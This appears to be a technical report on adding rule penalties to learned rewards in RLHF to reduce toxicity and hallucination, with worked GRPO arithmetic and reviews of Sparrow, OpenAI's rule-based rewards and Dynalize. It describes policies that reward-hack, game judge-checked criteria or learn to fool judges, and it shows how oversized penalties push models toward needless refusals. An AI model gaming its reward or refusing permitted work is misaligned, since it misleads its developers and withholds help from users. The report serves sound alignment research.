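# Rule-based penalties added to learned rewards to reduce toxicity and hallucination in language models

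## How a learned reward and a rule penalty are combined

A language model trained only to predict text needs further training to become a usable assistant. One widespread method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model to those comparisons, then use its scores to train the first. The first model is called the *policy*, and the second model's score is the *learned reward*.

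Human preferences capture qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or a sense of how much detail a question deserves. They are less precise for targeting specific faults. An annotator may like a funny answer that is abusive, or a confident one that includes an invented date, and a reward model trained on that annotator's preferences will learn to favor such answers. Developers therefore add *rule penalties*, which are deductions from the reward for faults that a program or another model can flag. The faults covered here are toxicity (insulting, threatening or hateful text) and hallucination (false or unsupported statements presented as fact).

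A rule penalty can be combined with a learned reward in a single line of code, but the effect on what the policy learns is harder to predict. This is because the usual training algorithms compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses or with a predicted reward, and a penalty can shift that comparison even for responses that broke no rule.

### From preferences to a score

Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick the better one. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each response gets a score $r$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between the scores:

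$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In practice, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers take an existing language model, attach a small output layer that yields one number, and adjust it to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the collected comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the other.

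The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change the result. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and a score of −1 or 2 does not by itself show whether a response is good or bad. The scores also have no upper limit.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, and the reward model scores them at 3.0 (helpful but toxic), 2.4 (helpful and clean), 1.0 (bland) and 0.2 (a needless refusal). The toxic response leads the clean one by 0.6, which the formula converts to a 65% chance that an annotator prefers it. A lead of 1 corresponds to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Deducting 1 from a response's score therefore cancels a lead that would give it a 73% chance of being preferred, provided the scores have not been rescaled.

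### From a score to an update

Training on this score alone tends to go wrong. The policy finds text that the reward model overrates, and the score climbs while quality stalls or falls, which is *reward hacking*. The standard brake is a KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the starting model. Kullback-Leibler divergence averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of how much likelier each response is now than it was under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ then has to maximise

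$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Lambert derives the policy that would maximise this expression exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula also implies that, in the long run, subtracting $p$ from one response's reward multiplies its weight relative to the others by $e^{-p/\beta}$, which is never zero for a finite $p$. A deduction of 3 leaves about 5% of the original weight when $\beta = 1$, and a deduction of 1 leaves about one part in 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

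In practice, training moves toward that optimum in small steps, each of which uses *advantages*. An advantage measures how much better a response scored than a baseline. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The two main algorithms differ in how they compute the baseline.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a critic, a further copy of the language model that forecasts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is what the response earned beyond the forecast. PPO usually takes the KL charge out of the reward token by token, before it computes the advantage, and then maximises

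$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, and $\rho$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that generated the response. Clipping limits each batch's influence because a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once the token has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely.

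Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the critic. The saving is large, since the critic is typically the same size as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and lets them serve as one another's baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

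Every token in a response shares that response's advantage, and the KL penalty is normally a separate term in the loss. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so magnifies small differences on prompts where all the responses score nearly alike. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) only subtract the mean in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*.

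### Who applies the rule, and what "hard" means

The simplest way to enforce a rule is with a program that matches strings, such as one that searches for listed slurs or checks that required fields appear in the right order. It is predictable and takes little compute, but it misses any insult that avoids the listed words. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, handles paraphrase better. It returns a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold that counts as a violation. A *judge* is a language model that reads the response against a written rule and answers yes or no. Judges can handle rules that no word list could express, such as "makes a claim the source does not support", but they take more compute and also make mistakes. To reduce the compute needed, Baldo and colleagues use a fairly small judge to check each response against all the active rules in one pass, while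 a larger model writes new rules in the background. *RLVP* (2026), which covers penalties that a program can verify, warns that a learned judge of compliance doesn't prevent gaming, because the policy can learn to fool the judge.

A fixed deduction triggered by a yes-or-no verdict is often called a *hard penalty*. In optimisation theory, a hard constraint cannot be violated for any gain elsewhere, but a hard penalty may still be outweighed by a high learned reward. In the illustration, the toxic response still scores 2.0 after a deduction of 1, well above the bland answer and the refusal. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against treating violations as deductions for this reason. If the reward has no upper bound, there is no guarantee that the deduction will always exceed what the agent can gain from a violation. In any particular training run, learned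 rewards do stay within a finite range, so a developer who has measured that range can choose a deduction that exceeds it. A deduction that large has side effects, which the arithmetic below shows.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a case from medical consultation in which the reward was a weighted sum of criteria that a judge checked, with no learned reward. A policy that missed the one decision that mattered could recover the lost points by adding advice nobody had asked for. In one response to an emergency, the call to 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. During training, the share of criteria met rose, while appropriateness, measured on separate criteria from physicians, fell below that of the untrained model. The medical criteria were sound, and the fault was in summing them.

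A true constraint would rule out a toxic response whatever its score. Training by reward cannot quite do this, because a language model gives almost any string some probability, however small. A reward can at most ensure that a violating response never scores higher than a compliant one. To block toxic text outright, a developer needs to filter the finished output, and the filter will be only as accurate as its detector.

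### Four forms of combination

Write $r_{\text{RM}}$ for the learned reward and let $h$ equal 1 if the response breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The most common design is subtraction:

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

Baldo and colleagues use this form with $\lambda = 0.5$ for each rule broken. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI add a weighted sum of a grader model's verdicts to the reward model's score. Subtraction suits a score without a natural zero because shifting every learned reward by a constant doesn't change how responses compare. It also penalises each violation separately and preserves the learned ranking among responses with the same penalty, so a helpful toxic answer still scores higher than a useless toxic one. Its drawback is the compensation just described. Overlapping rules are a smaller problem.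 They penalise the same fault more than once, so Baldo and colleagues use an extra check to discard a proposed penalty if an active one already covers the behaviour.

In an override, the violation replaces the learned reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{RM}} & \text{if } h = 0 \\ c & \text{if } h = 1 \end{cases}$$

With $c = 0$, the override lowers the toxic response in the illustration from 3.0 to 0, as would a deduction of 3. But if the response had scored 9.0, the deduction would leave it at 6.0 and ranked first, while the override would still set it to 0. A milder version sets the reward to $\min(r_{\text{RM}}, c)$ when the rule is broken.

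The constant $c$ has to be lower than any reward a clean response might earn. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents on a judge's rubric scores with no preference model, gives a fixed −0.5 to any run that hits the length limit before finishing. It also deducts 0.6 from a finished run with an empty reasoning trace. A finished run with no reasoning and a rubric score under 0.1 would therefore end up below −0.5, which is worse than not finishing. An override also gives every offending response the same $c$, so the policy cannot learn that a mild violation is better than a severe one.

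Several designs enforce the same priority in other ways. In *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe granting one reward only when another has passed a threshold. They recommend this because raising the weight on the more important objective often failed when the other objective was much easier to satisfy. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) merges the advantages so that a secondary reward can never lift a response the primary reward disfavours above one the primary reward favours. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) keeps the rules out of the reward and uses them to discard whole groups of failing responses before the update. When the researchers instead added the rule verdicts to the main reward (which was not a preference model), results got worse on two tasks, and on a text-revision task the policy collapsed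 into making no revisions.

A third form multiplies the learned reward by a factor for each rule:

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} \times \prod_k f_k$$

In *CARE* (2026), which also starts from rubric scores, each factor is 0 or 1, so a single violation reduces the whole reward to zero and a second adds no further penalty. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses the softer factor $1 - \lambda_k v_k$, where $v_k$ is the share of reasoning steps that show a given flaw and $\lambda_k$ is less than 1. This factor never reaches zero, so no single category of flaw can cancel the whole reward, but the penalty still grows with the share of flawed steps.

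Multiplying a Bradley-Terry score by a penalty can raise the score of a bad response, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 4 from all four scores in the illustration changes no predicted preference, but it puts the toxic response at −1.0, the clean one at −1.6, the bland one at −3.0 and the refusal at −3.8. Multiplying the toxic score by zero as punishment then raises it to 0, the highest of the four. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* makes the same objection to zeroing a negative reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a pass-or-fail check, such as whether code passes its tests, by a learned score for how human the output looks. That score comes from a model trained to tell human writing from the policy's, not from a preference model. If the learned score could be negative, passing the check more often could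 lower the total, so the paper uses a probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. The product needs no weight to balance the two terms, and style counts only once the output is right.

The last form sets a *constraint limit*. The developer names a maximum permitted rate of violations $d$ and leaves the weight to adjust itself:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{RM}}] \ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \mathbb{E}[h] \le d, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{h} - d)\big)$$

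Here $\hat{h}$ is the share of recent responses that broke the rule, and $\eta$ is a step size. With a limit of 1% and an observed rate of 4%, the weight $\lambda$ rises by $0.03\,\eta$. When the rate falls below 1%, the weight decreases. This is called the Lagrangian method because $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to GRPO and stresses that yes-or-no costs make the limit easy to state, because it is a rate. A developer can justify a limit of one toxic response in a hundred more easily than a penalty of 2.7.

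The limit applies to an average, however, and a violation in any single response still incurs a finite deduction of $\lambda$. Even a limit of zero does not prohibit violations outright. The observed rate can never fall below zero, so the weight would never decrease and would rise with every violation.

### What the size of the penalty does

The four invented responses show how a deduction works its way through GRPO. Take a penalty of 3 on the toxic one. The rewards become 0, 2.4, 1.0 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.94 (dividing by four, the size of the group). The toxic response gets (0 − 0.9) / 0.94, or −0.95. The same calculation for other penalties gives these advantages:

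| Response | Learned reward | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but toxic | 3.0 | +1.22 | +0.70 | −0.95 | −1.69 |
| Helpful and clean | 2.4 | +0.68 | +1.16 | +1.59 | +0.89 |
| Bland | 1.0 | −0.59 | −0.46 | +0.11 | +0.51 |
| Needless refusal | 0.2 | −1.31 | −1.39 | −0.74 | +0.29 |

With a penalty of 1, the toxic response scores 2.0, which is above the group's average of 1.4, so the update still makes it more likely. This can change as bland answers and refusals become rarer and the average rises. In a later group with three clean responses at 2.4 and one toxic response at 2.0, the average would be 2.3, so the update would make the toxic response less likely. With a penalty below 0.6, the toxic response would still score higher than the clean ones, and the update would keep making it more likely.

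A penalty of 3 does what a designer would want, making both the toxic response and the refusal less likely, and the clean, helpful answer gains more than under any other penalty in the table. At 10, the toxic response lowers the group's average to −0.85, which puts every other response above average, so the needless refusal earns a positive advantage just for not being toxic. In this group, the toxic response's advantage turns negative once the penalty passes 1.8, and the refusal's turns positive once it passes 5.8. These thresholds depend on the responses' scores and would differ for another prompt, so no single fixed penalty falls between them for every prompt.

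The larger penalty also shrinks the differences between the clean responses. The helpful answer leads the refusal by 2.33 at a penalty of 3 but by only 0.60 at a penalty of 10, although their learned rewards are the same in both cases. If the penalty grew without limit, all three clean responses would converge on +0.58 and the toxic one on −1.73. The update would then train the model to avoid toxicity but do almost nothing to make it more helpful.

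Not dividing by the standard deviation solves the second problem but not the first. If only the mean is subtracted, the clean answer keeps its full lead of 2.2 over the refusal at every penalty, but the refusal still scores +1.05 at a penalty of 10. The pressure towards refusal is limited, because the helpful clean answer still earns about three times the refusal's advantage at that penalty, and the refusal loses as before in groups where no answer breaks a rule. Experiments are needed to determine how often this pressure prevails.

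In a controlled test, *RLVP* trained agents on the penalty alone, with no reward for completing the task, and success fell to zero in every run. The agents avoided penalties by achieving nothing. Too large a penalty can do damage even when a reward is present. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tried five penalty weights between 100 and 1,000 on a control problem that did not involve language. The policy failed to learn the constraint at the smallest weight, and training became unstable at the largest. In a related test, a yes-or-no bonus about as large as the standard deviation of the advantages dominated the ranking, and the policy collapsed, which did not happen with a bonus half that size. These sweeps used a single random seed and a task far from chat, but they fit the arithmetic above, in which the effect of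 a penalty of 3 depends on the spread of the scores around it.

### Separate normalisation, and penalties that cancel

The gaps in the last column shrink because GRPO adds the signals together and then divides the sum by its standard deviation, which the penalty has inflated. Girgis and colleagues show that when training uses several rules, the effective weight of rule $k$ is $\lambda_k\,\sigma_k / \sigma_S$, where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of violations of rule $k$ within the group and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the combined reward. Since every term is divided by $\sigma_S$, strengthening a toxicity penalty can also unintentionally weaken the learned reward and other penalties, such as one on invented citations.

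Liu and colleagues show that in a group of two responses, combined rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce identical advantages, so the size of a penalty no longer matters, only its effect on the order. Both groups of researchers propose normalising the learned reward and each rule separately within the group, then adding them up. In the illustration, with equal weights, this gives −0.51 for the toxic response, +1.25 for the clean one, −0.01 for the bland one and −0.73 for the refusal. Raw deductions of 1, 3 and 10 now give the same result, because normalisation puts them on the same scale. The clean response's lead over the refusal stays at 1.99 whatever weight the penalty gets. Liu and colleagues then rescale across the whole batch so that advantages do not grow as rules are added.

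Even with separate normalisation, the refusal still turns positive once the penalty's weight exceeds about 2.3 times that of the learned reward. Rare violations are also penalised more than common ones. The normalised penalty is 3.87 for a single violation among 16 responses, 1.73 for one among four, and 1.0 when half the group violates the rule. And as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, signals that rise and fall together reinforce each other in the sum, so two toxicity rules that usually fire on the same responses will have more effect than their weights alone would give them.

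A fixed penalty has no effect on the advantages when every response in the group breaks the rule, whether the two signals are normalised before or after they are added. Suppose all four invented responses were toxic and each lost 3 points. The mean would drop by 3 and the standard deviation would not change, so the advantages would match the "No penalty" column exactly, and the response that annotators like best would still get +1.22. Normalising separately gives the same result, because a signal that is constant across the group contributes zero. In PPO the penalty cancels more gradually, as the critic's forecast comes to include it. The same problem arises when a reward scores two kinds of failure equally. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *TruthRL*, which trains on a verifier's verdict with no learned reward, that if a false answer and an "I don't know" both score −1, a group with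 only those two gives the policy no signal about which is better.

In this situation, under subtraction, the policy still learns from the learned reward as though the rule did not exist. An override gives every response the same $c$, and multiplication by zero gives every response 0, so all advantages are zero and only the KL term still acts on the policy, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) observes of groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. This avoids reinforcing the toxic answer with the highest learned reward. A constraint limit can do worse than the other three forms. Prompts on which the policy always breaks the rule keep the overall violation rate above the limit, so the penalty weight keeps rising. The rising weight has no effect on those prompts, where the penalty cancels, but it has its full effect on mixed groups, where a heavy enough penalty starts to reward needless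 refusals.

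## Adding penalties while leaving the learned reward in charge

When a penalty is subtracted from a learned reward, the learned reward still measures the overall quality of an answer, and the penalty corrects a specific fault. The argument for this arrangement is that preferences capture qualities that are hard to write down as rules. If no response to a prompt breaks a rule, all the penalties are zero and the learned reward alone determines the ranking. Developers can therefore correct one fault without redefining quality everywhere else.

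### An early version: Sparrow

DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow already worked this way. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for it, including bans on threats, insults, stereotypes and financial advice. Raters picked the best of several replies, and their choices trained a preference model. In a separate task, raters tried to talk the agent into breaking a single rule and recorded whether it had. Those judgements trained a rule model that estimates the probability of a violation. The agent's reward was the preference score plus its average score for following the rules, with small programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. Because the two models' outputs had different ranges, the researchers normalised each one before adding them.

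Training on the preference score alone made raters prefer the agent's replies much more often than the starting model's, but also made the agent break more rules. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did training on adversarial conversations. Combining the two gave the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting agent to the starting model. The final version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

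Training did not improve results on five rules, three of which concern toxicity (stereotypes, microaggressions and insults). Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on all five, partly to spare the raters. They also suspected that many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rules and had unknowingly chosen replies that broke them. If so, the preference score rewarded some of the same replies that the rule score penalised.

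### OpenAI's rule-based rewards, step by step

Sparrow's rule model needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used only 518 labelled responses because they had a language model check responses against the rules.

Their method breaks a written policy into 21 *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology, uses threatening language or includes disallowed content. The researchers had observed that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

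Rules then rank responses by their combinations of propositions, and the ranking depends on the request. If a user asks for malware, the best response is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and working code ranks last. If the user asks how to steal a base in baseball, refusing is a mistake. The rule set therefore penalises needless refusals directly, which a toxicity penalty alone doesn't do. In the previous section's four-response illustration, a deduction of 10 for toxicity gave the needless refusal a positive advantage. Also deducting more than 1.4 for refusing would make that advantage negative again.

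The grader is a language model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. It receives a proposition with a few worked examples and answers yes or no. The method uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes", so a borderline response incurs only part of a penalty. These are not hard penalties in the strict sense. The probabilities, plus five more for how likely the response is to fall in each tier of the ranking, make up the features $\phi_i$. There are between 18 and 23 of them, depending on the type of request, and the total reward is a linear sum:

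$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

To find the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts: an ideal one, some with chosen flaws, and an unacceptable one. They had specified the flaws, so they knew the correct order without asking annotators. They then minimised a hinge loss over all pairs in which the rules rank $y_a$ above $y_b$:

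$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + r(x,y_b) - r(x,y_a)\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response leads by at least 1. In the illustration, the toxic answer leads the clean one by 0.6, so the pair adds 1.6, and deducting 1.6 from the toxic answer's score removes the loss. Deducting more would not reduce the loss further, and the fitting procedure slightly discourages large weights. The procedure thus sets the size of the penalty from the learned reward's scores, which is safer than guessing it. The result is still a compromise, because all prompts of the same type share one set of weights.

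Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The 518 hand-labelled responses were used to tune the grader's prompts. Across four graders of increasing size, average accuracy on these responses was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, with the largest grader roughly the size of GPT-4. On insulting language, the smallest grader was right 2% of the time and the largest 99%. Average accuracy can also hide bias, such as the tendency of toxicity classifiers to flag some dialects too readily.

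### What the rules achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. They trained the first on helpfulness data alone. For the second, they added human safety data to both the demonstrations and the reward model. The third used the helpfulness reward model plus the fitted rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers to 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a refusal, without seeing which model had written each answer. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 classified responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real chats.

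| Training signal | No disallowed content (human raters) | Safe requests not refused (human raters) | No disallowed content (unsafe chat prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| With fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The rules made the model safer while increasing refusals by about one point, whereas the human data increased them by more than 13 points. OpenAI's combined score for the two columns of human ratings is 97.1 for the rules and 95.8 for helpfulness alone, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the human evaluation by itself is weak evidence that the rules improved the overall balance. The test on unsafe prompts is stronger evidence because the gap is nearly ten points and the judge was not used in training. Scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed.

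The main objection to leaving the learned reward in charge is that the model can produce more disallowed content than one trained on human safety data. In the same table, the model trained with rules produced disallowed content about one time in 20 on the unsafe prompts, against one in 80 for the model trained on human data. A developer who cared only about the worst outputs would choose the human data and accept the refusals.

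Further experiments on a medium-sized model test the components separately. The appendix table of raw figures appears to have its two column headings swapped for most rows. As printed, the model is less safe with hand-set weights multiplied by ten than with fitted weights, but the paper's text describes fixed weights as potentially safer and more prone to over-refusal. The figures in this report follow the text.

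| Training signal (medium model) | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Helpfulness, after demonstrations of ideal replies | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| The same with fitted rules | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| The same with hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| The same with hand-set weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% |
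| Human safety data with fitted rules | 96.2% | 91.7% |

The synthetic responses marked as ideal also served as demonstrations for the policy to imitate before reinforcement learning. These demonstrations account for 4.3 of the 9.6 points of added safety, so crediting the whole gain to the penalty overstates its effect.

The hand-set weights gave the tiers of the ranking evenly spaced scores, from +1 for an ideal reply to −1 for disallowed content. Multiplying these weights by ten produced a safer model, but it refused about 12% of safe requests, roughly twice the rate under fitted weights. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which an oversized penalty begins to reward refusals. At their original size, the hand-set weights led the model to refuse in the prescribed style only 2.9% of the time, against 76.7% with fitted weights. The gap between an ideal refusal and a clumsy one, two-thirds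 of a point, was probably too small to outweigh differences in the learned reward.

In the last two rows, the rules correct a reward model that was biased towards refusal. Adding them raised the share of safe requests met by about 16 points and lowered safety by 3 points. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the rules raised the share of safe requests met from 80.1% to 90.8% with no loss of safety. The rows for that model do match the printed column headings.

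Mu and colleagues found that as the grader grew, needless refusals fell while safety stayed about constant. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on safe requests, but in only 5% on requests that called for a firm refusal. A developer who uses a smaller grader should therefore expect a model that refuses more safe requests, and might mistake those refusals for greater safety.

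OpenAI has used the method in its products. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company developed and applied it, and The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports, citing OpenAI, that it has been part of the company's safety stack since GPT-4 launched.

### Why not teach the rules to the reward model?

A developer could instead give the rules to annotators and train the reward model on comparisons that follow them. There would then be one reward signal, with no separate penalty to balance against it. Mu and colleagues tried this for their human-data baseline, but their first attempt failed because the trained model refused every safe request in the evaluation set, which also gave it a perfect safety score.

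The cause was an imbalance in the comparisons. The researchers had asked annotators for varied responses to each prompt but hadn't specified how many safe requests should include a low-ranked refusal, and only a third did. Good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers corrected the imbalance by adding a refusal, from a list of about 50, to the comparisons for every safe request. The human-data rows in the tables above use the corrected data, so the medium model still refused about a quarter of safe requests after the change.

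This was a single mistake in data collection that a more careful team might have avoided. But the researchers discovered it only after a full reinforcement learning run, and fixing it meant editing the data and training again. A rule outside the reward model applies as soon as the policy writes a needless refusal, whatever the balance of the preference data. The grader's prompts need tuning too, but a corrected prompt applies immediately to every response.

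### Rules extracted from preferences

Writing 21 propositions and a ranking for each type of request takes expert time. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, automated the writing. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 256 pairs of responses, told it which one had won, and asked it to justify the choice. They then had it extract rules from its own chain of reasoning and merge the duplicates, which left 1–2% of the original number. During training, a small language model checks each response against every rule, and the share of rules satisfied, $s$, enters the reward:

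$$r = r_{\text{RM}} + 10\,s - 7.5$$

The constant 7.5 shifts every response's reward equally, so it cancels when GRPO compares responses. The rest is equivalent to deducting $10/K$ for each broken rule, where $K$ is the number of rules. Wang and Xiong sampled only two responses per prompt, so the factor of 10 matters only when it changes which one has the higher reward.

The extracted rules raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 21.6%, against 16.8% for the best baseline with the same reward model. This benchmark uses a model judge to compare answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. The gain was much smaller on held-out prompts from the training dataset, at 77.2% against 76.1%. Wang and Xiong also trained for a second pass over the data to look for reward hacking. After step 52, quality on the training distribution began to fall for plain GRPO and for a version with a length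 penalty. It held steady for the run with rules and for a baseline with settings tuned to limit length, though that baseline finished about 5 points behind the run with rules on AlpacaEval. These checks used only 128 prompts each.

The rules look less important in an ablation. The checking prompt counted a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise. Two variants that dropped this condition, the scaling, or both won 14.5% and 16.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, below the best baseline. (The ablation table mislabels this column.) Much of the gain therefore depended on a hand-written correction for wordiness and on getting the weight right.

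Rules extracted from preferences also inherit the annotators' mistakes. If annotators reward a funny insult, a model asked to explain their choices is unlikely to produce a rule against insults. Extraction can make a learned reward easier to understand and harder to exploit, but rules that correct the annotators' mistakes have to come from another source.

Choosing a weight for each of many rules is a separate problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. Rules whose ratings were spread more evenly over the scale, and so had higher entropy $H_k$, were worse at predicting which response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another. The researchers therefore weighted each rule in proportion to $e^{-H_k/2}$ and combined the rule scores without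 a separate preference score. The resulting reward model ranked responses better than one with equal weights on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a test for reward models.

However, entropy is a questionable guide for weighting rules against rare faults. A rule against threats will rate nearly every response as clean, so it will have low entropy and a high weight even if it misses most threats. Also, a rule meant to overrule annotators can be expected to predict their choices poorly.

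### Penalties written during training

These rules are all fixed before training begins, but the faults a policy learns depend on the reward model it trains against. Baldo and colleagues therefore wait for faults to appear before penalizing them. Their method, Dynalize, uses the subtraction described earlier, deducting 0.5 for each fault the judge finds. A single deduction cancels a reward advantage that would give one response a 62% chance of being preferred over another. The set of active penalties, called the *buffer*, changes during training.

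Every five steps, a large language model receives 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, labeled with their reward-model scores and whether their advantages were positive. It looks for recurring flaws in the responses with positive advantages, which training is reinforcing, since the learned reward already discourages the others. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts, and at most one is added to the buffer per round. A penalty is removed when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

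Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling replies and short stories, training for 200 steps on each. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model on readers' preferences. They measured quality on two outside benchmarks that use a language model as the grader. MindEval scores simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

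| | Learned reward only | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, final step | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| EQ-Bench, final step | 54.8 | 60.5 |

When the model was trained on the learned reward alone, that reward kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The penalties mostly prevented the fall. Stopping the run without penalties at its best checkpoint would have recovered about three-quarters of the difference between the two runs at the final step, so a team with a trustworthy outside benchmark could get much of the benefit by stopping early. Stopping early requires such a benchmark because the learned reward never fell and so gave no sign of the decline. The best checkpoint with penalties was also better than the best one without them.

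Late in training, the learned reward was lower with penalties than without (0.92 versus 1.00 for counselling, and 10.93 versus 12.19 for stories). In both tasks, a developer who judged the two runs by the reward model would have picked the one without penalties, which was worse.

The faults were mostly habits of style. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% under the learned reward alone. It also rose under Dynalize until a penalty covering such openings entered the buffer. Almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. By the end, more than 90% of counselling replies from the run trained on the learned reward alone showed at least one of the 20 faults Dynalize had found. That run averaged over four faults per reply, compared with fewer than two with penalties. Some habits spread into the model's private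 reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the story task, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the results. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations, the lead late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. About half of the gain came from one of MindEval's five scales, which measures natural, unformulaic language and rose by 1.14 points. Clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19.

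An alternative is to repair the reward model once the faults are known. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 new comparisons to the original set of roughly 30,000 and retrained the model. In each new comparison, a high-scoring reply without the listed faults beat a reply that had one. The new reward model was no more accurate on test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy exploited it too, mostly in new ways. Many of the original penalties had targeted padded replies, whereas one of the new faults was a counsellor ending conversations with a single word such as "Night." Training on conversations of several turns, in which the reward model could see the policy repeating itself, didn't prevent exploitation either.

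This is the best evidence for adding penalties during training rather than trying to perfect the reward model beforehand, but it has limits that matter for toxicity and hallucination. The counselling conversations and their reward model are private, so outsiders can't repeat that half of the study. The experiments didn't target toxic text or false statements. And the method can act only on faults the policy already shows, so it suits common habits much better than rare harms. If 1% of responses contained a fault, the 32 responses the proposer reads would include it under two different prompts only about 4% of the time. A fault in one response out of 1,000 would be absent from 60% of full training batches of 512, so even an existing penalty for it would soon be retired. Toxicity in a well-behaved assistant is similarly rare, so it needs a rule that is written in advance and stays in force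 even when nothing triggers it.

### Could a written rubric replace the learned reward?

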